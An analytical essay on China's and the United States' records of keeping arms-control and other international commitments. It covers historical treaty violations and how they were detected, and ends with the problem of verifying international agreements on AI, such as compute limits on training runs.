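Any limit on advanced AI would depend mainly on China and the United States, whose companies build the most capable systems. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the race between them could drive humanity "off a cliff". Both countries have used force in ways that many governments considered illegal, and both have gone back on commitments, though mostly in different ways.

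### Wars with neighbours and with inspected states

China attacked India along their disputed Himalayan border in October 1962 and declared a ceasefire a month later. It gave up most of the land it had taken in the east but kept the Aksai Chin plateau in the west. The two governments had promised in 1954 not to attack each other, in an agreement on trade with Tibet that expired a few months before the war. In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, which had just overthrown Cambodia's Chinese-backed government, and withdrew within a month. Beijing described both wars as counterattacks in self-defence.

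China belonged to almost no arms treaties at the time of either war, so neither is much of a guide to how it treats them. It joined the ban on biological weapons in 1984, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and has fought no full-scale war since 1979. A border clash with India in June 2020 is more revealing. India accused China of massing troops in breach of several border agreements, one of which forbids soldiers to open fire within two kilometres of the line between the two armies. At least 20 Indians and four Chinese died, but the soldiers fought with clubs and stones and did not shoot.

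The United States has gone to war far more recently than China. In 2003 the American and British governments argued that the Security Council had already authorised the invasion of Iraq. The Council had allowed force in 1990 to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region, and the 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to disarm. In November 2002 the Council found Iraq in material breach, and the two governments said this breach revived the 1990 permission. Many international lawyers replied that only the Council could decide how to respond to a breach of terms it had set. The 2002 resolution did not authorise force, and the American ambassador had assured other members that it contained no "hidden triggers". Before invading, the two governments sought a further resolution, but dropped it when they could not get the votes.

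In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and a much larger war followed in 2026. The United States told the Security Council that the 2025 strikes were collective self-defence on behalf of Israel, which was already fighting Iran. Supporters pointed to Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and to its stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Critics answered that the UN Charter permits self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, or at most when one is imminent. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies had said that Iran was not building a bomb.

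Whether or not the American attacks were legal, Iraq and Iran had both admitted inspectors. UN teams were still working in Iraq days before the invasion, and the Iranian sites that were attacked had been under regular international inspection. A government that fears inspections will help an enemy attack it, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, can now cite both cases. China's nuclear weapons make a similar attack on it very unlikely, but they do not remove the worry about what inspectors might learn.

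### Rejected rulings and disputed promises

In 2016 an international tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part and called the award null and void. It had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and later used a clause that lets states keep disputes over sea boundaries away from tribunals. China argued that the clause covered the Philippines' case. The argument is weak, because under the convention the tribunal decides whether the clause applies.

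The United States had behaved in much the same way thirty years earlier. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The US government had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Simone argues in *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* that powerful states risk little by such conduct because other states seldom penalise them.

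In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy and its existing rights and freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, which the authorities have since used to jail opposition politicians. Britain calls this a breach of the treaty. China replies that Britain has no say over Hong Kong after the handover and that any government may protect national security. The first argument is hard to reconcile with promises that run until 2047. But Britain, like Ukraine after it gave up its warheads, had nothing left to withhold, because it had already handed over the territory.

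Dodge and Hochberg draw mostly on trade, arguing that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its national power to prevent others from enforcing them. When it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, China promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. American officials say that Chinese authorities kept demanding it informally. A US Congressional Research Service memo notes that the United States had not taken this complaint to the WTO, though in 2018 it did challenge China's written licensing rules. China amended those rules the following year. Unwritten pressure is much harder to prove, especially when the companies facing it want to stay in the Chinese market.

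### China's exports and weapons programmes

China's record on exporting weapons technology improved only partly after it made commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that in the 1980s Beijing sold nuclear materials without international safeguards, mainly to earn foreign currency. It also helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and exported missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. In the 1990s it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, pledged not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors, and tightened its export controls. It had an incentive to do so, because Congress had made civil nuclear cooperation conditional on such changes.

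Official American reports indicate that the Chinese government has stopped taking a direct part in nuclear-related transfers and sales of complete missiles, but Chinese companies have not stopped. In April 2026 the State Department called entities in China the main source of a range of equipment for Iran's ballistic missiles. Weak capacity might once have explained China's failure to prevent such trade, but Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, said in 2017 that after 20 years of too little effort "it becomes a choice". China and the United States also disagree about Chinese nuclear exports to Pakistan. China has built five power reactors at one Pakistani site, and the United States accepts only the first two as consistent with the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004.

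The charges about chemical and biological weapons are vaguer. American officials have raised concerns about Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could serve as weapons, but have not produced evidence of a chemical arsenal. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department says that China had an offensive biological programme until at least the late 1980s, and that nobody has verified that it was dismantled. If the dates are right, the programme continued for several years after China joined the treaty. That would be a covert violation, though far smaller than the documented Soviet one.

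The US government estimates that China has expanded its nuclear arsenal from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020. This build-up breaks no treaty, because China has never accepted a limit on its warheads.

### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Both countries signed that treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. China calls the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

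The seismic evidence is thin. The treaty's monitoring network detected two events twelve seconds apart, both far below the roughly 500 tons of explosive force that it can reliably detect. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Washington says China muffled the blast in an underground cavity. In hard rock, according to a 2012 American scientific study cited by Liang, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test would resemble one of 10 to 20 tons. The weak signal therefore doesn't establish whether a test took place.

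On-site inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows it only after entry into force. Newsday reports an American official's complaint that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. The refusal is suspicious, though China is usually secretive about nuclear matters. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 did not mention such a test, although it came out nearly five years after the alleged date. Officials may not yet have analysed the data, or may have kept it secret. By September 2026 the two governments were discussing American doubts in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear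 Tests* (2026).

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

A better-documented test of whether China keeps its commitments began in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The United States had been preparing sanctions in the weeks before. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, describes the agreement as a political commitment that tacitly exempted spying for national security. The leaders did not define the boundary between the two kinds of spying. The agreement provided for help with investigations and a hotline, but not for verification.

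In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 into the networks of American organisations. Lawfare reads the company's chart as showing that active intrusions fell from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015, with each intrusion counted in every month it lasted. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters in June 2016 that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

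But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. China may have promised to stop something it was already cutting back, much as von Stein found that governments had mostly changed their conduct before they accepted the monetary obligation.

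FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on its customers' networks, so more careful hacking would have produced the same decline. The Council on Foreign Relations takes roughly this view, arguing that Beijing wanted to avoid getting caught rather than to stop spying. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks after the pledge. Some went after navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so the company could not tell whether these intrusions broke the agreement.

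In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also told Reuters that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. If both statements are right, China was violating the agreement but hacking American companies less than before. Burke suggests that Beijing may never have meant to comply for long, may have seen the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama, or may have treated the theft of dual-use technology as a matter of national security. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right, but the vague boundary made all of them easier to defend.

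American officials now make a similar complaint about AI. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones) on an industrial scale. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this. Distillation can breach American companies' terms of service, but no treaty forbids it. As with missile parts, it raises doubts about whether Beijing would restrain its companies, but it doesn't show that Beijing has broken a commitment of its own.

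### American exits

The United States has mostly been open about giving up arms commitments. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that the country needed defences against missiles from hostile states and terrorists. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

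The nuclear deal with Iran was a political agreement, not a treaty, although the Security Council endorsed it. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that some limits expired too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The United States restored its sanctions and, as Simone recounts, threatened foreigners who traded with Iran, so the remaining parties could not deliver the benefits they had promised. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year after the American withdrawal.

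In 2020, after the United States had abandoned its obligations under the Iran nuclear deal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that it was still a party to the deal and could use it to reimpose UN sanctions. The Federation of American Scientists found this unconvincing, since his own department had told the Senate that the withdrawal was complete.

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 over Russia's 9M729 missile. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It accused Russia of restricting flights, but European members wanted to keep the treaty. Russia left in 2021. Both American withdrawals followed the treaties' own procedures. China has no comparable record of withdrawals, but it has also joined few treaties that limit its own forces, so it has had fewer to leave. In July 2024 it broke off nuclear talks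 with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

The United States destroyed all its chemical weapons, but it missed the treaty's original deadline of 2007 and an extended one of 2012, partly because people living near the storage sites opposed incinerators. It was then openly in breach of the treaty for eleven years. The last two destruction plants finished in June and July 2023, according to the U.S. State Department, and international inspectors verified the destruction.

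### Whether institutions prevent cheating

Dodge and Hochberg write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" on Cold War arms treaties, while Communist Party members would make sure that Chinese organisations disobeyed rules on AI. The first claim has some basis. The Defense Department has groups that check whether its programmes comply with arms agreements, Congress can hold hearings, and journalists can publish what officials want to hide. The State Department also found that the United States kept all its arms agreements in 2024, but this is less persuasive evidence because the government was judging itself.

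The phrase "any form" is too strong. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin for five years after President Nixon ordered such weapons destroyed. After September 2001 the CIA tortured prisoners at secret sites abroad, although the United States had ratified a treaty against torture. Government lawyers wrote secret opinions that defined torture so narrowly that the methods seemed lawful. In both cases American institutions failed to prevent the misconduct but eventually exposed it.

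American law can also permit a breach. Simone describes a rule under which a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, though the country's international obligation remains. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese labourers who had left the United States from returning, contrary to a treaty of 1880, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Vagts (2001), in *The United States and Its Treaties*, cites more recent violations, including a repeated failure to tell foreign prisoners of their right to contact their consulates. Congress also allowed the president to refuse inspections under the chemical weapons treaty on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain.

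Chinese institutions do not ensure cheating either. If they did, the government would not have ended its direct nuclear-related transfers, and its soldiers would probably have used their guns in 2020. But China has no legislature, press or courts that can expose the government against its will, so a secret violation there would be less likely to be revealed from within the country. American institutions raise the chance of detection (p in the compliance condition), but no institution in either country makes detection certain.

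Those institutions have done little to stop the United States from openly withdrawing from treaties. Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and the Trump administration ignored the requirement. Regular elections may make withdrawal more likely, since each new president can reject a predecessor's agreement.

### The dangers of covert violation and open exit

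A state that does not know its treaty partner is violating the agreement keeps restraining itself while the violator gets ahead. Suppose a banned weapon takes 24 months to build. If a state builds it secretly and its partner finds out after 18 months, the partner has six months to respond. If the state instead gives six months' notice of withdrawal and starts building only when the notice ends, the partner has 30 months. For weapons that are slow to build, open withdrawal is usually much less dangerous than secret violation.

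That changes when a state can build the weapon quickly. If building it takes two months and the state leaves the treaty without notice, its partner has only two months to respond, less than under the slow secret programme. Work that the treaty permits can also shorten the time, as when Japanese designers prepared the battleship Yamato before the naval limits expired. Notice also does little for a partner that has already given up something it cannot quickly recover.

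Openly leaving a treaty also does some harm that a small covert violation does not. It can end inspections and data exchanges for everyone, damage relations with the remaining members, as Schmidt found, and free the other side from limits that were working. After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limit. But covert violation leaves a partner unsure what it faces, so the partner may respond too late or to a weapon that does not exist.

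Given the two countries' records, the United States has more reason to fear that China would hide a violation, or let its companies commit one, than that China would suddenly withdraw. China has more reason to fear that a new American president would abandon the agreement. Better monitoring of Chinese sites would ease the American fear but not the Chinese one.

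## How treaty violations were detected, and how long it took

A state's gain from a covert violation depends on how long the violation stays hidden and how long it continues after others find out. The table covers six of the best-documented cases. "First detection" is the earliest specific evidence that outsiders have acknowledged having, and "public charge" is the first formal accusation by a government or an inspecting body. Several dates are approximate, and intelligence agencies may have known more than they have admitted.

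| Violation | Start | First detection | Public charge | Means of detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Several years before 1983 | July 1983 | January 1984 | American satellite | Moscow agrees to demolish it, 1989 |
| Biopreparat | About 1974 | 1979 (first clues); 1989 (full scale) | 1984 | Anthrax outbreak, then a defector | Russia admits the programme, 1992 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | July 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspectors with special powers | Inspectors dismantle it |
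| North Korea's plutonium | 1989 or earlier | July 1992 | April 1993 | Inspectors' samples, then American satellite images | Freeze in 1994, nuclear test in 2006 |
| 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | About 2008 | July 2014 | American intelligence | Russia deploys it; the treaty ends in 2019 |
| Syria's chemical arms | October 2013 | 2014 | By July 2020 | Inspectors' checks, then the fall of the government | Inspectors find weapons in 2026 |

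Inspectors were the first to raise suspicions only in North Korea and Syria, both times by finding faults in the state's own declaration. All the violators had also used force abroad (North Korea invaded the South in 1950, for example), but the table includes them because they cheated on a treaty.

Intelligence agencies have also guided much of the inspectors' work. Baker looked at the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had special powers because Iraq had lost a war. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider a human source the surest way to find hidden warheads or nuclear material.

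Intelligence agencies have a better record than their famous mistakes suggest. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, the researcher Alex Bollfrass measured how accurately four countries' intelligence services had tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, though that figure may overstate their skill if many of the estimates were about countries with little to hide. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the American overestimate of Iraq's programme in 2003 was unusual. Bollfrass also found that estimates tended to be better where the IAEA inspected more strictly. Even inspectors who only check the accounts at declared plants make it harder to run a secret programme alongside those plants.

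### Watching the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile, but the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main differences were that the SS-25 had three stages instead of two, and that its second stage was 20 centimetres longer. The negotiators needed a way to tell the missiles apart without letting Americans into the factory:

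1. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They watched its gates and patrolled its perimeter day and night, but could not go inside.
2. They weighed and measured any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile.
3. They X-rayed the railcar to find the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister.
4. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and look inside it.

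Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States was not assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the main purpose of the inspections at Magna was to make the arrangement reciprocal. The Soviet team checked vehicles carrying missile stages or any other cargo above an agreed size.

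The first inspectors reached both plants on 2 July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect. The X-ray system took much longer because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to put up the buildings for it. In June 1989 it was still far from ready. It came into regular use only at the end of March 1990, after a dispute over how it worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For nearly two years, the Americans relied on measurements and opened canisters.

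No evidence has emerged that either side smuggled a banned missile out of Votkinsk or Magna. The inspectors may have deterred it, or neither government may have wanted to try. The inspectors could confirm compliance at only one factory in each country.

The right to keep inspectors at the two plants lapsed on 31 May 2001. However, Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range missiles, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* by DTRA, the US defence agency that ran the monitoring site. They were still watching the plant's gate in the late 2000s, when Russia began testing the 9M729, but that missile was being developed elsewhere, at the Novator design bureau. When START expired in December 2009, its successor, New START, dropped permanent monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

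### Nuclear safeguards before and after the Additional Protocol

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the original system, which dates from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, taking samples, and leaving seals and cameras behind. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of enough to make a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics consider that figure far too high.

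These audits have worked well at the sites they cover. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility under these safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so while under safeguards, and Iraq put some of its secret facilities in buildings next to declared ones.

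The negotiators had left this gap partly on purpose. They expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and did not believe governments would let inspectors move freely. The IAEA could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation.

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to adopt. It widens inspectors' access in several steps:

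1. The state declares more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material.
2. The IAEA compares this with satellite images, other public information and intelligence tips.
3. Inspectors can visit the newly declared places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country.
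4. If the samples leave a question open, inspectors can look around and measure radiation at that location.

A state can still say it is unable to provide access to a particular place, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, for example at a neighbouring site.

Sampling can reveal past uranium work because the work leaves particles that are hard to clean up completely. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites in Iran, at least some of which other states had told them about, and found processed uranium at all three. Iran struggled to explain the uranium, and because it cooperated only in part, the IAEA could not establish exactly what Iran had done at the sites.

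Apart from Iran, no state is known to have pursued a nuclear weapon while the protocol was in force there. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a state planning a secret plant has good reason not to adopt the protocol. Baker himself calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work. The checks are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

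### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it declared its nuclear material. Its officials said that technicians had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor. The amount they reported, about 100 grams, is far too little for a bomb.

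Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains that laboratories in Europe and the United States then found three things wrong with the declaration.

The most striking finding was that the swabs pointed to plutonium separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount present shows how long ago the separation took place. After one year there should be about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of the remaining plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16.

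The plutonium in the waste also had a different share of plutonium-240 from the plutonium North Korea had separated. Plutonium from the same fuel rods should have had the same mix of isotopes, so North Korea had probably processed other fuel as well. The isotopes also indicated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

North Korea answered that waste from an experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove boxes. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. It might have been a few tens of grams from a small research reactor, or several kilograms from the main one.

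The missing waste could have narrowed this down, and American satellites had photographed two places where it might be. One was an outdoor site that North Korea had covered with earth and landscaped. The other was a two-storey building near the plutonium plant. In later pictures, earth hid the lower floor. When inspectors visited in September 1992, they saw only what looked like a one-storey building under military control.

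North Korea refused to let the IAEA's inspectors return. It said that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work, and it objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. An honest state might have refused for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, but the IAEA had said it only wanted to know what was under the floor, and had offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

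On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. Less than eleven months had passed since North Korea's declaration.

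The response was much weaker than the detection. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts that in May the Security Council voted only "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but kept the inspectors away from the waste.

A year later, North Korea destroyed the best remaining evidence. The IAEA wanted to test a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the reactor to learn whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the reactor so fast, with a machine previously unknown to Western intelligence, that inspectors could no longer tell where each rod had been. Albright estimated that this fuel contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five weapons, on top of the 6 to 13 kilograms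 that North Korea might already have separated.

The United States then sought sanctions, but China and Japan resisted, and North Korea said that sanctions would mean war. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea settled on the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA supervision in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the waste sites. In Fischer's interpretation, the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, as long as North Korea made no more.

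That was a defensible choice, and the freeze lasted until late 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA had caught it lying fourteen years before the test, but had no power to force its way into a building. The governments that could coerce North Korea disagreed about whether to do so, and feared a war.

### The treaty without inspectors

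The Biological Weapons Convention has no body that can do what the IAEA did in 1992. Checking compliance works roughly as follows:

1. Members are supposed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes. Many do not, and nobody verifies what the others send.
2. A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation or call a meeting of the parties.
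3. If this fails, it can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

Suspicions can last for decades when there are no official samples to compare with a state's declaration. Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspectors. Wan and colleagues blame major powers for blocking it. The United States rejected the draft outright in July 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence programmes without catching a determined cheat.

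The first argument has some merit, because a laboratory can make a dangerous quantity of germs in ordinary equipment and clean up quickly. But inspectors might well have noticed a programme as large as Biopreparat, or at least made it harder to expand.

### Whether more dangerous weapons get stronger inspection

Data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, allow a broader comparison of the rights that treaties give inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses the data to study 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

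In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 percent of the time, partly because of the scale of the work. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which its members could hardly arrange among themselves. An international body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. International bodies used cameras, sensors and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

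However, the two-party treaties better protected national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that states use to monitor each other. They contained all ten clauses that forbid interfering with these sensors and all seven bans on concealment. A state in a larger treaty can usually still watch the others by satellite, but they have not promised to avoid interference or concealment.

In 2026, *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tested whether governments insist on the strictest checks for the most dangerous weapons, using 31 agreements from the same database. It scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access had the most weight, with somewhat less given to whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover.

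Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but with large exceptions:

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

The Biological Weapons Convention scores about half as much as a treaty on unarmed observation flights, although germ weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute such exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strong inspections because each had something the other wanted to inspect. This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not test it because none of the six features measures politics.

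The scores also depend on the chosen weights and describe inspection rights on paper. New START ranks second, although its inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Even so, the data make it unwise to assume that a treaty will have strong inspections because the technology is dangerous or a partner has a bad record, since governments must also be able to get the other side to accept them.

### Not seeing, seeing too late, and seeing without acting

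Detection failed in different ways in these cases, and better sensors would have helped in only some of them. Iraq's nuclear programme and Biopreparat went unseen because inspectors in Iraq looked where the government told them to look, and there were no inspectors in the Soviet Union. Wider access or an earlier defector might have exposed both programmes.

Late detection did more harm in some cases than in others. American satellites could photograph objects a few inches across, yet they missed a ten-storey radar at Krasnoyarsk for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes this to cloud and the long northern nights. The delay did little harm, because American analysts did not expect the radar to work until 1987. North Korea's violation took perhaps three years to expose, but by then the country may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two,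 in a form it could hide almost anywhere.

Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring of Russia's 9M729 missile was adequate, because Washington accused Russia before it had finished testing the missile, and Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them five years later. But ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* dates the start of development to the mid-2000s, so Russia had most of a decade before anyone publicly accused it. Washington still had time to respond, but nothing it tried stopped the deployment.

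In several cases the longest delay came after detection. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) described the Krasnoyarsk radar within weeks of its discovery and criticized the Reagan administration's silence. Four years later, officials were still debating whether to call the radar a material breach. According to a document in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, one argument against doing so was that Washington had already known about it for four years.

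Governments can have better reasons to delay an accusation. The evidence needed to persuade other countries may reveal how it was obtained. Coats said that whenever Washington raised the 9M729, Russia demanded more information to work out how the Americans had detected it. Real uncertainty may also have caused some of the delay, since Russia had designed the separate tests to look lawful.

Violators with powerful allies are even harder to confront. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's suspected site, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not used such rights when a great power was protecting the suspect. Russia protected Syria, and China usually softened the Security Council's response to North Korea.

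## What an AI agreement would have to verify, and with what tools

The American inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a missile of known length. An AI agreement would mostly restrict what happens inside computers, so how well anyone could check it depends on what the parties promise. Governments and researchers have discussed several kinds of promise:

- Compute limits: nobody trains a model with more than an agreed number of operations.
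- Declarations: each party reports its large data centres, its large training runs, or both.
- Tests before release: nobody releases a powerful model until it has passed agreed tests, for example of how much it would help someone make a biological weapon.
- Limits on military use: the parties keep AI out of certain decisions, such as whether to fire at a person.

The activities covered by compute limits and declarations leave the clearest physical traces. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Testing leaves hardly any trace, so nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether a company ran the tests, or whether it later released the model it had tested. Limits on military use may be harder still to check, since a drone that waits for a human to approve each shot can look identical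 to one that does not.

Governments are nevertheless discussing military use in formal UN talks. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook straight away, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The talks are held under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

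Even binding rules would need some way to verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they could tell the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20 by the neutrons its warhead gave off. No equivalent instrument shows what an AI system will do in battle. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. A state could also show inspectors a weapon with approved software and then install different software.

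*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed survey of the options for AI, co-written by Mauricio Baker, who wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification. It argues that many different rules lead to the same technical problem of establishing what models, data and code a party used. Once others know that, they can run whatever tests the agreement requires. This is why so much of the work on verification concerns chips and data centres. The paper adds that someone still has to show that the rule itself reduces the danger. A state could prove that it had trained a model within the permitted number of operations, and the model could still be dangerous.

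### How long a prohibited run would take

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. In a large run, a chip like Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of computing power, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time needed to reach the limit with N chips is:

10^26 / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

The run would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips. On 100,000 chips it would take about 29 days, so a monitor who visited the site every three months could miss it entirely.

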